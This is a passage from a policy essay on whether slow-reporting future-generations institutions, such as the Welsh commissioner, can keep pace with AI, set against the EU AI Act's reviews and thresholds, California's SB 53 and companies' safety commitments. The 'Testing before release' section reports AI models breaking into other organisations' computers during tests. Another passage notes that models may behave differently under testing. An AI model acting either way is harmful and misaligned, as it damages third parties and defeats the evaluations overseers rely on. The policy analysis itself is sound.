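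| Threshold that officials can amend | Officials' judgement that it is out of date | Power: changing the rule takes less time | Officials leave it alone, or it measures the wrong thing |
| If-then commitment | A stated capability or event | Power: people settle the response before the event | Nobody can measure the trigger, or the promiser rewrites it |

A sunset clause can justify acting on weaker evidence. In the case of the schools that dismissed their reading assistants after adopting an AI tutor, the government needed the probability of harm to be above five in nine before it limited the tutor's use, because an unnecessary limit would last ten years and cost £20 million. If the limit expires after two years, an unnecessary one costs £4 million, and the threshold falls to one in five. But if the tutor does prove harmful, lawmakers must vote for the limit again, and the tutor's maker can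 avoid a renewed limit by delaying the vote.

The AI Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to adjust parts of the law for five years from August 2024. That power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects, whereas a sunset clause would end it unless lawmakers acted. Automatic renewal prevents an accidental lapse but removes most of the pressure to reconsider.

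In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision. Recent amendments to the AI Act let the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, run a sandbox for the whole EU. Small and medium-sized companies get priority. This could help a start-up with a new diagnostic tool, but it means regulators will learn less about the largest developers.

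### How the AI Act took shape

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI systems according to their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, for example, while a spam filter would not. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, which were well under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

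| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the Council agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply, for example on manipulative AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
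| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2029 | The first full review is due |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The long negotiation had one advantage, because a law passed in 2022 might have left these models out. But lawmakers noticed the gap because ChatGPT became famous while they were still negotiating the text, and they can't count on the next important development arriving before a law is finished.

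### A threshold that officials can move

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

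Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text takes the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

This test is useful because a developer can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers have to plan their computing well ahead, so they should know in advance that they will cross the threshold. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks.

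However, computation measures the effort that went into a model, not its abilities. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The Act therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that officials can introduce further thresholds, or designate a particular model because of its number of users or its access to tools. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

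An amendment to the number takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and both together can end it early by approving the amendment. This is slow compared with the few weeks OpenAI needed to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, but the number doesn't have to change with every new model. A delay of three to six months is probably acceptable if officials watch the trend and start early, and the bigger danger is that they won't start an amendment at all.

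### What the first yearly review found

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check once a year whether to amend the EU AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Its first report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force.

The Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies and others, and studied 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025. The incidents came from a database that draws mostly on news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved closer study.

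The review found one potential gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament had already backed a ban on such "nudifier" systems by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the deal that negotiators reached on 7 May, 13 days before the review came out. The published review therefore can't have prompted the ban, although officials may have shared its findings earlier.

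On most other questions, the European Commission thought it was too soon to judge. Authorities could not yet enforce the existing bans, and the high-risk duties had not begun. That is a good reason to wait before assessing how well the rules work, but a weaker reason not to extend them to new harms, which can develop whether or not the existing rules are in force.

The review also shows that this kind of evidence tends to miss slow harms. One concern governments raised was AI for personalised learning. The Commission decided that systems for independent study mostly did not pose a high risk, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. But a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a system causes no slow harm, because a database built from news stories is more likely to record a fake video of a politician than a slight yearly decline in how much a million children read.

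The yearly check covers only the two lists. The Commission must report on the Act's broader categories and on the AI Office by August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by August 2029. It must repeat both reviews every four years after that, which is also how often the Welsh commissioner now reports.

### Which duties moved, and who benefits

The European Union enacted the ban through a broader set of amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. Companies that already had text or image generators on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial. The regulation did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date for enforcing them.

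The longer delays happened because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee compliance were both late. Companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had explained in detail how.

A delay also lets more technology become entrenched. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling copies. For example, a company launching a recruitment program in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable. Now it can sell that program for years without complying, unless it changes the design significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

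The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in July 2026, less than eight months later. So the EU can change its AI law fairly quickly when enough people want to, and in this case ordinary politics worked faster than the planned review.

### Testing before release

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's case affected three organisations, and that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies.

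It is unclear whether those powers apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models not yet on the market, and the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models that developers use only for research before release. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover risks from technology still in testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter the first test of the rules, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that lawyers disputed the Act's scope.

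The exemption makes sense for harms that depend on adoption. A recruitment program cannot reject applicants before it is released, and regulating every experiment would burden researchers for little benefit. But a model that can break into computers may do harm before release if its developer tests it carelessly, so a law that takes effect on release may start too late. The Commission could argue that some of the models were already on the market, or that the duty to manage systemic risk covers how a company tests later versions. Courts have not settled either point.

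*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still studying the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. By then, more than four months had passed since the disclosures without a formal investigation. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, set off at once and do not first have to decide whether anyone broke a law. The AI Act lets officials punish companies, but a body that only investigated would have less to prove before it could start.

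### Faster instruments

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their public release. This is much closer to the pace of AI development, and it would let officials see a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model. Officials can test what a model can do in 30 days, but they can't learn how people will use it in that time.

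The order disclaims any licence requirement, but a company may hesitate to refuse a government that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month. Lawfare's analysis of the framework calls it a licensing system in practice. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the examinations change anything, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). An executive order can be written quickly, but it can be revoked just as quickly.

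California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has more formal provisions for review. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, the state's technology department must also advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions, which cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department gathers the evidence and the legislature decides, a separation that McCray and his co-authors found in successful programmes. But the department can't change the threshold itself, so California's may take longer to amend than the EU's.

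Companies' own if-then commitments can respond faster than either. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. In each, the company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards if a model develops them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had such an ability. It did this without waiting for proof of harm or needing anyone's permission.

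An AI company can change its own safety commitments without anyone's permission. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, as TIME (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Some revision is sensible, because the first versions relied on guesses about abilities that no model yet had. But a company is most tempted to weaken a commitment just before keeping it becomes expensive. SB 53 would at least require a large developer to publish such a change and its reasons.

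The International AI Safety Report has also become more frequent. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. The report then judged yearly publication too slow to keep pace with AI, and two shorter updates followed in October and November, before the second edition in February 2026. Short updates on a few fast-changing subjects are a good compromise because experts don't have to rewrite the whole report. They help with the information problem by bringing K forward, but a government that takes two years to respond will gain only a few months from them.

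### What changeable rules cost

Companies object that they cannot invest sensibly if rules keep changing. McCray and colleagues suggest that some would even prefer a badly designed rule to one that changes and upsets their plans. For example, when the AI Act's August 2026 deadline was delayed, a company that had already hired auditors to meet it had spent the money 16 months early, while a rival that had done nothing saved it. Both now have reason to think that waiting to comply may save them money.

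Lawmakers had to choose between flexibility and certainty when they set the new dates. The Commission had proposed an if-then rule, under which the duties for high-risk uses would begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them. This was reasonable, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

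Companies may also use every review to weaken the rules. Carvão and colleagues draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that companies with a lot at stake have more reason to influence regulation than members of the public, who each have only a little. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Campaigners with small budgets may therefore prefer a permanent rule to one they have to defend at every review.

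The evidence on this is mixed. The EPA's reviews both tightened and loosened limits. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a ban, but they also delayed several duties and softened one that required companies to ensure their staff understood AI. Lawmakers made all these amendments outside the scheduled review process, so a rule without planned reviews isn't safe from lobbying either. A planned review at least gives opponents of a change time to prepare. Independent scientists and the right to sue the agency for delays seem to have protected the American air-quality reviews. The AI Act's yearly review has less of this protection because the Commission both assesses the evidence and decides what to propose.

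The most serious objection to triggers is that they require measurements that may not exist. Meckel and colleagues criticise the AI Act for assuming that companies can quantify risks in advance. Companies can count training operations accurately, but the count is a poor indicator of whether a model can design a pathogen. Tests of that ability are less reliable than the count, particularly when a model behaves differently under testing.

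Developers could deal with this as Anthropic did in 2025, by applying the safeguard when tests cannot rule out the danger. If a test misses a dangerous ability in one out of five models that have it, a developer that adds safeguards only when the test finds something will release a fifth of its dangerous models without them. If it also adds safeguards after ambiguous results, it will catch more of those models but burden some harmless ones. That is usually worthwhile when the safeguard is a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. It is much harder to accept when the commitment is to stop training, so the strictest commitments most need a reliable test.

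## Could a future-generations institution act within AI's window, and what would it need?

An institution that relied on reports every four years would usually act too late to affect a fast change in AI, though it could be early enough for changes that take decades. Quicker procedures help only when the evidence arrives before the technology is entrenched. If entrenchment comes first, it helps to have made commitments in advance or choices that can still be reversed. The Welsh commissioner already has quicker tools than his reports, but public bodies can reject most of his advice, so a faster timetable would solve only part of the problem.

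### A model of response time

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how much of the delay comes from the reporting cycle. It splits R, the time an institution needs to respond, into three parts:

R = W + A + C

W is the wait for the next report, A is the time public bodies take to answer it, and C is the time they take to carry out what they have agreed. The response is timely if R is no longer than the window for action, E − K.

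Suppose reports come out every four years, and the evidence is equally likely to arrive at any time between them. The average wait is then two years. If public bodies take six months to answer, two and a half years pass before anyone carries anything out. (In the earlier example of the AI tutor, the average was 42 months because ministers waited for an election before setting new objectives. Here they answer the report directly.)

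Two and a half years is a tenth of a 25-year window, a plausible length for a slow environmental harm such as groundwater pollution, but more than twice as long as a 14-month window. Nobody has measured the window for any AI harm. The 14-month figure is the time AI models took to go from failing nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it.

Averages hide the role of luck, since evidence sometimes arrives just before a report. If reports are T months apart, the chance of a timely response is

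P = (E − K − A − C) / T

as long as the result lies between zero and one. With a 14-month window, a six-month reply and no time at all for carrying out the recommendation, the chance is 8/48, or one in six. If carrying it out takes four months, the chance falls to one in twelve, and if it takes eight months, there is no chance. With the 25-year window, the response is always in time unless carrying it out takes more than twenty years.

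| Arrangement | Average wait | Investigation | Reply | Total before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every four years | 24 months | During the wait | 6 months | 30 months |
| Report every two years | 12 months | During the wait | 6 months | 18 months |
| Report every year | 6 months | During the wait | 6 months | 12 months |
| Ten-month review, opened at once | None | 10 months | 6 months | 16 months |
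| Three-month review, opened at once, with a quick reply | None | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |

Reporting twice as often isn't enough for a 14-month window, and neither is starting a ten-month review on the day the evidence arrives. A yearly report leaves two months to spare, but only if its authors can add new evidence until the day they publish. Only the last arrangement leaves public bodies much time to act, and it also requires them to respond quickly.

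### When speed is no help

Acting faster solves the pacing problem but not the hard version of the dilemma of control. Suppose a health board buys software that reads chest X-rays as well as its radiologists do, so it stops training new radiologists. In year five, the last of the trainers retires. In year eight, a study finds that the remaining radiologists no longer notice when the software is wrong. E is five and K is eight, so the window is minus three years. Even if a commissioner persuaded the board to act on the day the study came out, the last trainer would have been gone for three years.

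The board could have protected itself in year one by promising to test its radiologists every year without the software, and to expand training if their scores fell by a tenth. This if-then commitment would have worked only if the scores fell before year five. Alternatively, the board could have kept training four radiologists a year regardless of their scores. That would have cost money every year, but the board could then have changed its mind in year eight without rebuilding the profession from nothing.

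Both measures belong in year one, when the board has no evidence of harm and is probably satisfied with the software. A commissioner can help at that point, without predicting what will go wrong, by asking how the board would manage if it had to stop using the software. For a harm like this, having someone ask that question before the board signs matters much more than whether the commissioner reports every four years or every two.

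### Are these institutions too slow for AI?

The argument that they are too slow has three premises:

1. The window for acting on AI is shorter than two and a half years.
2. Future-generations institutions act through reports, which take about two and a half years to produce an answer.
3. An institution that responds after the window has closed cannot do any good.

If all three are true, these institutions can't do any good about AI.

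The first premise is plausible for harms that need only one capable model, particularly if somebody publishes its weights. It is less plausible for harms that grow as organisations adopt AI, such as the gradual loss of a profession, though some of those may have no window. A Welsh commissioner also has no power over most of the fast harms, because he oversees health boards and councils, not a developer in California. He has more influence over the slow harms, which depend largely on what public bodies buy and which workers they stop training.

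The second premise is the weakest. The commissioner has never had to wait for his main report before speaking, although the Welsh Government describes it as an "essential accountability mechanism". His predecessor, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned relief road for the M4 motorway during the consultation and again at the public inquiry, according to Nation.Cymru. Walker published *Don't take Wales backwards* in October 2026, ahead of another announcement about the M4, and called for a pause on data centres the next month. For a public statement, W can be a matter of days.

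The Act also places duties on public bodies that apply whether or not the commissioner has written anything. When pursuing their objectives, these bodies must follow five ways of working, which include thinking about the long term and preventing problems. Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* lists the bodies covered, including every local health board and Digital Health and Care Wales, which provides the health service's computer systems. Officials buying an AI system should therefore consider its long-term effects at the time of purchase, and if they really did, the commissioner's timetable would hardly matter.

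The third premise is true of the particular harm, but an institution might also gain something by being slow. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* discusses the twentieth-century fear of overpopulation. People predicted, for abstract, scientific-sounding reasons, that resources would run out. They were wrong, and their predictions inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China. A powerful institution for future generations might have supported these policies, and might have done so sooner if it could act quickly. An office that reports every four years has some time to see whether an alarm or a sales pitch holds up under scrutiny.

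This is a good reason to move slowly on measures that nobody can undo, but not on a three-month limit on a chatbot. Moving slowly also doesn't correct a bad forecast, and an institution may keep repeating one for years because it has already published it. Much of the stability people value comes from keeping the same goals for a long time, and a commissioner can do that while investigating quickly.

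*Foundations for the Future* (2021), which considers how to build institutions for governing AI, suggests giving them a mandate that outlasts election cycles and enough agility to keep up with a rapidly changing field. It acknowledges that agility is hard to design in advance, and that most earlier attempts to give the future a role in government soon failed.

### Early advice that nobody has to follow

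The argument from slowness also overlooks the more serious weakness that public bodies can ignore a recommendation. If one does, C is infinite whether the advice arrived in a week or in four years.

Wales's public auditors found in 2025 that the Well-being of Future Generations Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as BBC News reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. They found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and they singled out the health system. That is worrying for AI because hospitals are among the places where buying the wrong AI tool could do the most harm.

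The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has few ways to make public bodies listen. His deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the role is the weakest of three kinds of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, for example, can set legal standards and check that organisations meet them, whereas the Future Generations Commissioner is more like a coach. *Future generations law 'lacks teeth and funding'* (Haines, 2025) reports the economist Calvin Jones's evidence that the commissioners regarded naming and shaming as their only strong sanction. They were reluctant to use it, because public bodies that feel audited start ticking boxes.

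Even successes can be hard to attribute to the Act. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, scrapped the M4 relief road, as Howe had wanted, but he did not give the Act as a reason in his decision letter. Jones wondered whether Drakeford had left it out deliberately, to avoid a challenge in court. Jones also found it hard to imagine the same government introducing a default 20 mph speed limit without the Act. This kind of influence is real but diffuse. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales also claims some more specific results, such as getting the Welsh Government to address all types of pollution in all rivers, not only the protected ones.

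The proposed reforms therefore need to do different jobs. Some reduce the wait, some make public bodies more likely to act, and others bring long-term questions into a decision before it is made. All face the same basic democratic objection, that they give influence to people who claim to speak for the unborn but whom the unborn can neither choose nor dismiss.

### Shortening the wait

An event-triggered review would remove W. The commissioner would have to open an investigation soon after a stated event, such as three health boards replacing the same kind of specialist with software. He can already open a section 20 review at any time, so the trigger would mainly stop an overstretched office from putting the review off.

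The review would also have to be much shorter than recent ones. Howe's second review, which began on 31 January 2022, involved more than 40 evidence sessions, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review*. Walker announced the third, on energy, on 15 July 2026. He planned to spend July and August asking people what it should cover, and to announce its focus in October, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). The Commissioner's *Section 20 Review* (2026) schedules evidence gathering from November and the report for between April and June 2027.

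That is 9 to 11 months from announcement to report, or 15 to 17 including six months for replies. This is a sensible pace for energy policy, where the commissioner wants communities to have a say. For a sudden change in AI, he could ask one narrow question, use evidence that public bodies already hold, and publish within three months.

A critic could fairly object that triggers let an unelected office decide what elected politicians must discuss. The Senedd could answer this by writing the list of triggers itself and revising it every year. It could also let a minority of its members demand a review. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill suggest a similar trigger for studies of how a law would affect later generations. They defend longtermism, the view that improving the distant future matters enormously because so many people may live in it. Either way,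 the review would end in recommendations, and elected politicians would still decide.

Secure funding would remove the time a commissioner spends finding money for a review, which doesn't appear on any timetable. The current energy review covers only ten public bodies because the office lacks the resources for more. The Senedd committee suggested a quick solution to the office's accounting problem and a longer-term change in which the Senedd would appoint and pay the commissioner. The law would be changed by early 2029 so that the arrangement applies to Walker's successor.

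Jones made a more drastic proposal, that each public body covered by the Act should give the office at least 0.1 per cent of its budget. This would raise about £30 million a year, nearly 19 times the £1.6 million the office received. He warned that without a guarantee, a government that wanted to weaken the office could stop funding it.

An obvious objection is that voters should control public money, and many would rather spend £30 million on nurses. This is a strong argument against a fixed levy that no politician can touch, but a weaker one against the committee's plan, because the Senedd is elected too. The Auditor General already gets his funding independently of ministers, which is sensible because he has to criticise them. A modest reserve for urgent reviews would remove most of the delay and cost far less than the levy.

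Walker has also asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) proposes that the committee look for emerging risks, hold inquiries into them and examine all legislation for its long-term effects. Unlike Finland's committee, the Welsh committee could itself propose amendments to bills, which might save months between a warning and a vote. The commissioner would be its main adviser, as the Auditor General is for the committee that examines public spending.

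Such committees are becoming more common. Finland hosted the first world summit of committees for the future in 2022, with 26 countries, and by 2025 more than 70 parliaments took part, though attendance doesn't show that a committee acts sooner. Walker reports that Chile, Uruguay and Kenya are using parliamentary foresight to explore the implications of AI.

This reform raises milder democratic worries because voters can remove the committee's members. Some may still object that living people elect politicians to deal with their own problems, and that a committee for the future takes time away from those problems. One reply is that voters also care about what happens after the next election, and the committee could not pass anything without the rest of the Senedd. A more practical worry is that Wales may not need another body. Walker complained to the Senedd committee that Wales kept adding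 partnership structures without removing any. His paper partly addresses this by suggesting that the new committee take over work from existing ones. It also suggests rotating the chair every six or twelve months, which would connect the committee with others, but each chair might leave just after learning the subject.

### Making public bodies act

A right to start legal challenges would reduce C by making reports riskier to ignore, though it would not make them appear sooner. People who think a public body has broken the Act can now ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. Walker told the Senedd committee that this was difficult and costly, and that as far as he knew, none of the very few attempts to use the Act this way had received permission to proceed.

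The Senedd committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring such cases. Howe wanted a narrower power to go to court when a public body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. That would be easier to use, because a judge would have to decide only whether the body had responded to the review, not what future generations need.

Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, told the committee that some of the Act's duties already looked suitable for judicial review, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties govern how a body decides, so a court might make a health board reconsider its AI contract without telling the board what to conclude. A case could also take longer than the 14-month window. For AI, the main benefit would probably come from lawyers raising difficult questions before the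 board signs a contract.

Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said that leaving out legally enforceable rights had been an "intentional policy choice". One argument for that choice is that elected councillors should decide how to run their services, and a commissioner who can go to court might stop them. Against this, the elected Senedd created these duties, and a court that enforces them protects its decision. The risk of box-ticking is harder to answer. If Drakeford did leave the Act out of his letter to avoid a court case, a greater legal risk might lead more ministers to say less about it. The committee, which heard fairly evenly split views, supported letting the commissioner start legal challenges, but thought that strengthening enforcement powers too much might damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies.

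A limited power to delay decisions would instead move E later. A three-month delay would extend a 14-month window to 17 months, just long enough for a ten-month review, a six-month reply and one month to carry out the result. This works only when a decision by a public body causes the entrenchment. A Welsh commissioner could delay a hospital's contract to use a model, but not the model's release.

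John and MacAskill are wary of such powers. They infer from the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian offices that institutions with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. The Hungarian merger is only weak evidence for this. Still, a power to delay would let one appointed official obstruct elected politicians, who could abolish the office in response.

Strict limits would make the power to delay easier to defend. The commissioner could use it once per decision, for no more than 90 days, and only where reversing the decision would take years. The Senedd could end the delay at any time by a simple majority, so elected politicians would keep the final say. At most, the commissioner could make them vote in public to go ahead without waiting. The commissioner would have less power than Israel's had in practice, because a government in a hurry would not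 have to bargain.

### Asking before the decision

John and MacAskill prefer to begin with gentler reforms. One is a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve full time for about two years, earn roughly as much as legislators, call on experts and choose their own subjects.

A permanent assembly would not have to wait for an election or a report. It could also deliberate faster than existing assemblies, most of which bring together people with other jobs. Walker's paper describes two assemblies in the Basque Country, on mental health and on climate change, that each deliberated for about 40 hours over several months. A full-time assembly could fit those hours into one week, although its members would still need time to find experts and read what the experts wrote. In Ostbelgien,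 the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 randomly chosen citizens selects subjects and calls a separate assembly for each.

No government had tried a futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote, so their evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies. Ireland's 100-member assembly led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In the Basque cases they cite, officials adopted most of the recommendations. These examples show that governments sometimes act on such bodies' recommendations, but those citizens were speaking for themselves. It is less clear that people chosen from today's population would put later generations first, even if their mandate required it.

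Voters cannot remove assembly members, which troubles people who think political influence should come from elections. John and MacAskill reply that a random sample resembles the population more closely than a parliament does, has no obligations to donors or parties, and only gives advice. This advisory role makes the assembly more democratic but less effective, because the government can ignore it. They expect that ignoring the assembly would embarrass a government, which is plausible for a well-publicised report on abortion but less so for one on hospital software.

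John and MacAskill also imagine a second chamber of parliament whose members would represent only future generations, with pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. Because the chamber would have to approve every law, it would slow legislation, including any law meant to control AI quickly. They call the idea speculative and don't expect it soon.

Their most useful proposal for AI is probably the posterity impact statement. Supporters of a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a study of those effects before adopting it. The idea comes from environmental impact assessments, in which a developer must describe the damage a project may do and commit to reducing it. A bill that Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords would have gone beyond laws by requiring public bodies to consider at least the next 25 years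 when they proposed a change in spending or policy, or to explain why they didn't need to. According to Walker's paper, Italy has already introduced compulsory assessments of how its laws affect different generations.

W is zero because the study comes before the decision, but the information problem remains. In 1925 an official could have written an honest but useless statement about leaded petrol, and a 25-year forecast for an AI system would be mostly guesswork. John and MacAskill suggest that legislators might pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect a bill to cause, but someone would have to set the premium based on that guesswork.

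The requirement could also let anyone who wants to obstruct an elected majority do so by arguing in court that some detail of a long statement is inadequate. The usual reply is that the majority may still pass the law once it has published the statement, but this is convincing only if the statement is short and the grounds for challenging it are narrow.

Both problems shrink if the statement focuses on reversibility, as Collingridge would have advised. Suppose a council wants to replace its 20 benefits advisers with a chatbot. It can't say how the chatbot will affect poor families in 2050, but it can estimate how long it would take to return to human advisers and how much that would cost. If it dismisses everyone, recruiting and training a new team would take 18 months and cost £600,000. If it keeps four advisers who can train others, going back would take six months and cost £200,000. The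 council can put those figures on one page, and an opponent can check them before the vote.
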